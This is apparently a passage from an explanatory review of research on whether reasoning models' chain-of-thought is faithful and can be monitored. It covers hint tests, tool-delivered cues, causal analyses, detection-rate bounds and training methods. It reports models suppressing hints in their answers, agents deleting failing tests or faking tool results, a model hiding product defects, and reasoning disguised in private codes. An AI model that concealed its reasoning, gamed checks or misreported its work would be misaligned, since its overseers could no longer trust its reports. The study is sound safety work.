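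Young also retested R1 and got 74.8%, compared with 39% in the earlier test, so the results don't show that models became much more faithful in a year. The likely reasons for R1's higher score are that Young's hints were more explicit, that the judge model accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and that the hosted copy of R1 may have changed. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (January 2025), Chua and Evans used a similar test and found 59% for R1, against 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. None of R1's three scores is a fixed property of the model.

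The result also depends heavily on the choice of judge. Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, scored Qwen3.5-27B at 68.3%. A second method, which searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to three other models, scored the same responses at 98.9%.

How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those that claimed the model had given the same answer before.

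Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer. A rough keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked them to select one answer, which does little to encourage a discussion of sources. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will often not learn that the reasoning referred to the hint.

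#### Cues that arrive through a tool

In all these tests, the hint is part of the question. But an agent is at least as likely to come across something influential in a file or an email, as in the example of the comment about date bugs.

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models on questions of opinion, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. The models also received a cue about the user's views, worded the same way whether it appeared in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. For answers that matched those views, the researchers checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to them, which is a stricter requirement than mentioning the cue.

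All 15 models stated such a decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from a message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models also stated it less often when they had to infer the user's views from raw material, such as Slack messages, than when they got a summary. Instructing the models to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed the gap between messages and tools for only seven.

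This is the closest test so far to an agent reading a file. The direction of the result is very consistent, but the size of the gap is less certain. Answers matched the user's views in only 43% to 58% of cases, and some of those matches could be coincidence, in which case the model had not decided to match the user's views and had no such decision to state. If the models took less notice of tool results, more of the matches in those cases would be coincidences, which would widen the gap. The researchers also wrote the tool call themselves, so the models read something they hadn't requested.

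### Whether an unmentioned hint makes the reasoning unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these tests mistake incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. A model's computation involves a huge number of small influences, and no readable text could list them all. A trace may therefore omit a hint simply because it can't include everything.

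They first reproduced the usual result with three small Llama and Gemma models. The hint test classed at least 80% of the reasoning texts as unfaithful because the texts never mentioned the hint. They then ran other tests on those texts and found that the reasoning often affected the answer. When they replaced the reasoning with three dots, the answer changed in up to 60% of cases for one model and type of hint. They also made the models unlearn single reasoning steps. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the texts they could test contained a step whose removal changed the answer.

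To find out whether the hint itself worked through the reasoning, they separated two effects. Write P for the probability of the hinted answer:

direct effect = P(hint, original reasoning) − P(no hint, original reasoning)

indirect effect = P(no hint, reasoning written with the hint) − P(no hint, original reasoning)

Suppose the model gives the hinted answer a probability of 10% when it sees no hint. If adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning raises this to 25%, the direct effect is 15 points. If the probability is 40% without the hint but with the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it, the indirect effect is 30 points. Most of the hint's influence would then come through reasoning that doesn't mention it.

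With a hint from a Stanford professor, the indirect effect, which runs through the reasoning, was clearly above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions. It was larger than the direct effect on two of the sets for Llama-3-8B, but the direct effect was larger on two for Gemma. So the reasoning helped determine the answers and wasn't just added after the hint had determined them.

This supports the argument's second premise much more than its conclusion, because the indirect effect shows that a text is causally relevant but not that it gives the right reasons. If a hint leads a model to write a case for answer B, and that case leads it to choose B, the case is part of the cause. But someone who reads only the case will expect the model to choose B without the hint, and will often be wrong.

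Zaman and Srivastava also ran each question many times. Given 16 attempts, Gemma had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once. They take this as a sign that single texts are incomplete. But a model that mentioned the professor at random in 13% of its attempts would also reach 89% after 16, so the rise alone doesn't show this. Extra attempts barely raised the chance of a mention when the hint was in metadata or visual marks, which suggests that models treat a person's opinion as more worth mentioning. In any case, someone investigating an agent normally has only one trace.

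Their judge model was also weak. It caught only 31% of the texts that mentioned a hint, and only 36% of the texts it flagged actually mentioned one. They repeated the dots and unlearning tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held. They seem to be right that leaving out a hint doesn't prove the reasoning is unfaithful, and they don't claim that reasoning is always faithful.

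### What a trace can give away without explaining it

An observer may not need a full explanation of an agent's behaviour. If an agent writes, "I can't get this test to pass, so I'll delete it," a reader knows what it is about to do. The sentence may leave out why the agent gave up so soon, which could be an instruction to finish quickly or a habit from training. It is still very useful to an observer, and monitorability is about this kind of usefulness.

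*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures something similar. One model predicts how another will answer a question, first without and then with the other model's explanation of an earlier answer. With the explanation, the predictor corrected between 11.0% and 36.5% of its mistakes, depending on which model wrote the explanation. (If a predictor goes from 70% right to 79%, it has corrected 9 of its 30 mistakes, or 30%.) The conclusion was the same when the predictor saw reasoning text instead of an explanation. The explanations therefore contain information about behaviour, though most of the mistakes remained. The predictors were also models, so the result may not hold for people, who have done poorly when asked which step in a reasoning text led to which.

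*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known argument for expecting reasoning text to be useful. A standard language model passes information through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. When a task is hard enough to need more steps in sequence than the layers allow, the model has to write down intermediate results, so some of its reasoning must appear in the text. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models are less able to hide what they are doing when a task requires written computation.

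The argument doesn't apply to easy actions, such as deleting a test. It also doesn't guarantee that an observer can use the text a model needs. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that harder tasks consistently showed lower monitorability, the opposite of what one might expect. Perhaps hard problems produce more reasoning that is also messier.

#### Measuring how much an observer learns

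In December 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI proposed several tests in *Monitoring Monitorability*. Some add a cue and check whether an observer can detect its influence from the reasoning. Others check whether the observer can find a valid route to a correct answer, or spot a property of the behaviour such as cheating on a coding task. In practical settings, observers who had the reasoning did better than those who had only the actions. Longer reasoning was usually more informative. The researchers called the leading models of the time "generally—but not perfectly—monitorable".

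Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna look for answers that followed the user's views. Seeing the reasoning gave the model a clear benefit only when those views came from the user's message, not from a tool.

Fu and colleagues also found that OpenAI's measure for cue tests can be too generous. A model may give the hinted answer when it would have given the same answer anyway, and an observer who "detects" the hint's influence in such a case is wrong. Let *p*₁ be how often the model gives the hinted answer with the hint, *p*₀ how often it does so without, and *T* the share of hinted answers in which the observer reports an influence. Then:

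R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

(T + R − 1) / R ≤ true detection rate ≤ T / R

(A lower limit below zero counts as zero, and an upper limit above one counts as one.)

Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 50 of 100 runs with the hint and in 20 of 100 without it, so the hint caused at least 30 of the 50 answers. Suppose also that an observer reports an influence in 30 of the 50. Those might be the 30 that the hint caused, which would be a detection rate of 100%. But they could also include all 20 answers that the model would have given anyway, leaving 10 real detections out of 30, or 33%. OpenAI's measure gives the higher figure. The same problem affects the hint experiments, since adding almost any text to a question will sometimes change the answer.

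### The drop in GPT-6 Astra

The system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (the safety report released with the model in September 2026) reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". According to Davies and Bearman, the card also says that Astra can do a much wider range of tasks without writing any reasoning. This directly weakens the argument from hard tasks, because which tasks count as hard depends on how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning.

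Astra is also much better than OpenAI's previous models at changing its reasoning text on request. This makes the text weaker evidence of how the model reasons, but it doesn't prove that the text is unfaithful. As Davies and Bearman point out, a model may be able to disguise its reasoning and never do so.

OpenAI attributes the drop to Astra's greater ability, not to its design or to any training aimed at the reasoning text. News reports had suggested that Astra has a "looped" design, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly so that the model can do more computation between words. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed this. If greater ability is the whole explanation, other companies' models should show the same drop as they improve.

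Google DeepMind says that its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier models, but that its reasoning is still legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, though its own audits found that unfaithful reasoning was consistently present but becoming less common in more capable models. The companies use different tests, so nobody can yet say which model's reasoning reveals the most. Davies and Bearman recommend that the companies publish comparable measures and let qualified outsiders see the raw reasoning.

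Other late-2026 work, such as *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), found that reasoning can be coherent and sound helpful while defending a planted belief, with nothing in the text to show a reader that the belief was planted.

### Training models to write more informative reasoning

Since ordinary training doesn't reward informative reasoning, developers could add a reward for it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its reasoning makes its output easier to predict. The model attempts a task several times, and each attempt receives:

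reward = [log P(output | its own reasoning) − log(average P(output | each attempt's reasoning))] ÷ length of output

Suppose the date-test agent makes two attempts. In the first, it writes that the parser drops the offset, and it edits the parser. In the second, it writes that the test is wrong, and it edits the test. If the parser edit has a probability of 0.9 after the first text and 0.1 after the second, the average is 0.5, and the first attempt's reward is ln(0.9 / 0.5), or about 0.59, before dividing by length. If both texts had been "I'll fix the bug", the edit would have been equally likely after either, and the reward would have been zero.

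A model could also earn this reward by inventing a private code in which, for example, "lantern" means editing the parser. To discourage that, the method penalises changes in what the model tends to do after a given piece of reasoning, so words should keep their existing effects.

The researchers first tried this training on models whose reasoning they had deliberately made less informative. One was a version of GPT-OSS-120B that had learned to keep its reasoning short. On graduate-level science questions, its score for legibility and coverage had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The training recovered 56% of that loss, or less than 0.2 points, and kept 80% of the saving in length.

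The results were more striking for a customer-service model that had learned to hide product defects. Before the training, it denied the defect in 55.6% of the relevant cases, and an observer model caught 39.5% of these denials. After the training, it denied the defect in 24.5% of cases, and the observer caught 93.1% of the denials. The drop in denials is welcome, but it means that the training changed the model's behaviour as well as its reasoning, rather than only making existing behaviour easier to see.

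The gains were smaller for models that the researchers hadn't altered first. On the science questions, the share of GPT-OSS-120B's texts with at least one passage that clearly affected the answer rose from 41.9% to 45.5%, which could be due to chance. The texts also became about 60% longer, and a monitoring program can handle the extra length more easily than a person can.

The main limitation is that the reward favours reasoning that predicts the output, so "I'll edit the parser, because the user likes small changes" would score well even if the reason were false. Fu and colleagues say the reward can also encourage information unrelated to what an observer is looking for. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* notes that the information also has to be in a form the observer can extract. Anwar and colleagues say they don't know whether their gains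 would carry over to stronger agents whose reasoning became uninformative on its own.

Fu and colleagues tried a more direct approach, training models to describe the role of a cue in their reasoning. Scores generally improved, but sometimes only when calculated with one of the two limits of the detection rate. For Qwen3.5-4B on one task, the score rose by 12.45 points with the upper limit but fell by 6.22 with the lower, so it is unclear whether the observer got better at detecting real influence. Zaman and Srivastava had warned that this kind of training might teach a model to mention hints without making it more accurate about what drove its answer.

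### What a trace can support

A trace is good evidence of what an agent did. In the date-test run, the tool calls show that the agent edited the parser twice and didn't run the tests after the second edit. Agents have occasionally faked tool results, so someone who needs to be sure can compare the log with the files.

The reasoning and the final report are a good source of hypotheses about why. "The agent edited the parser because it drops the time-zone offset" is a sensible first guess, and so is "the comment in the test file sent it there". To choose between them, a programmer could restore the project to its original state and change one thing at a time:

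- Delete the comment and run the agent again. If it now edits the parser less often, the comment mattered, whatever the reasoning mentions.
- Keep the comment, but correct the handling of the offset and leave the test failing for some other reason. If the agent makes the same edit anyway, the stated reason wasn't necessary.
- On an open model, resample the passage about the offset, and compare the runs that mention the offset with those that don't.

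Each version needs many runs. The first two checks also work on commercial models. They can rule out a proposed reason or make it more credible, but they can't show that no other cause was involved, because people can test only the causes they have thought of.

Few people will go to this trouble for an ordinary bug, and they don't have to. They can note that the agent gave a time-zone bug as its reason for the edit, and leave open whether that was the actual reason.
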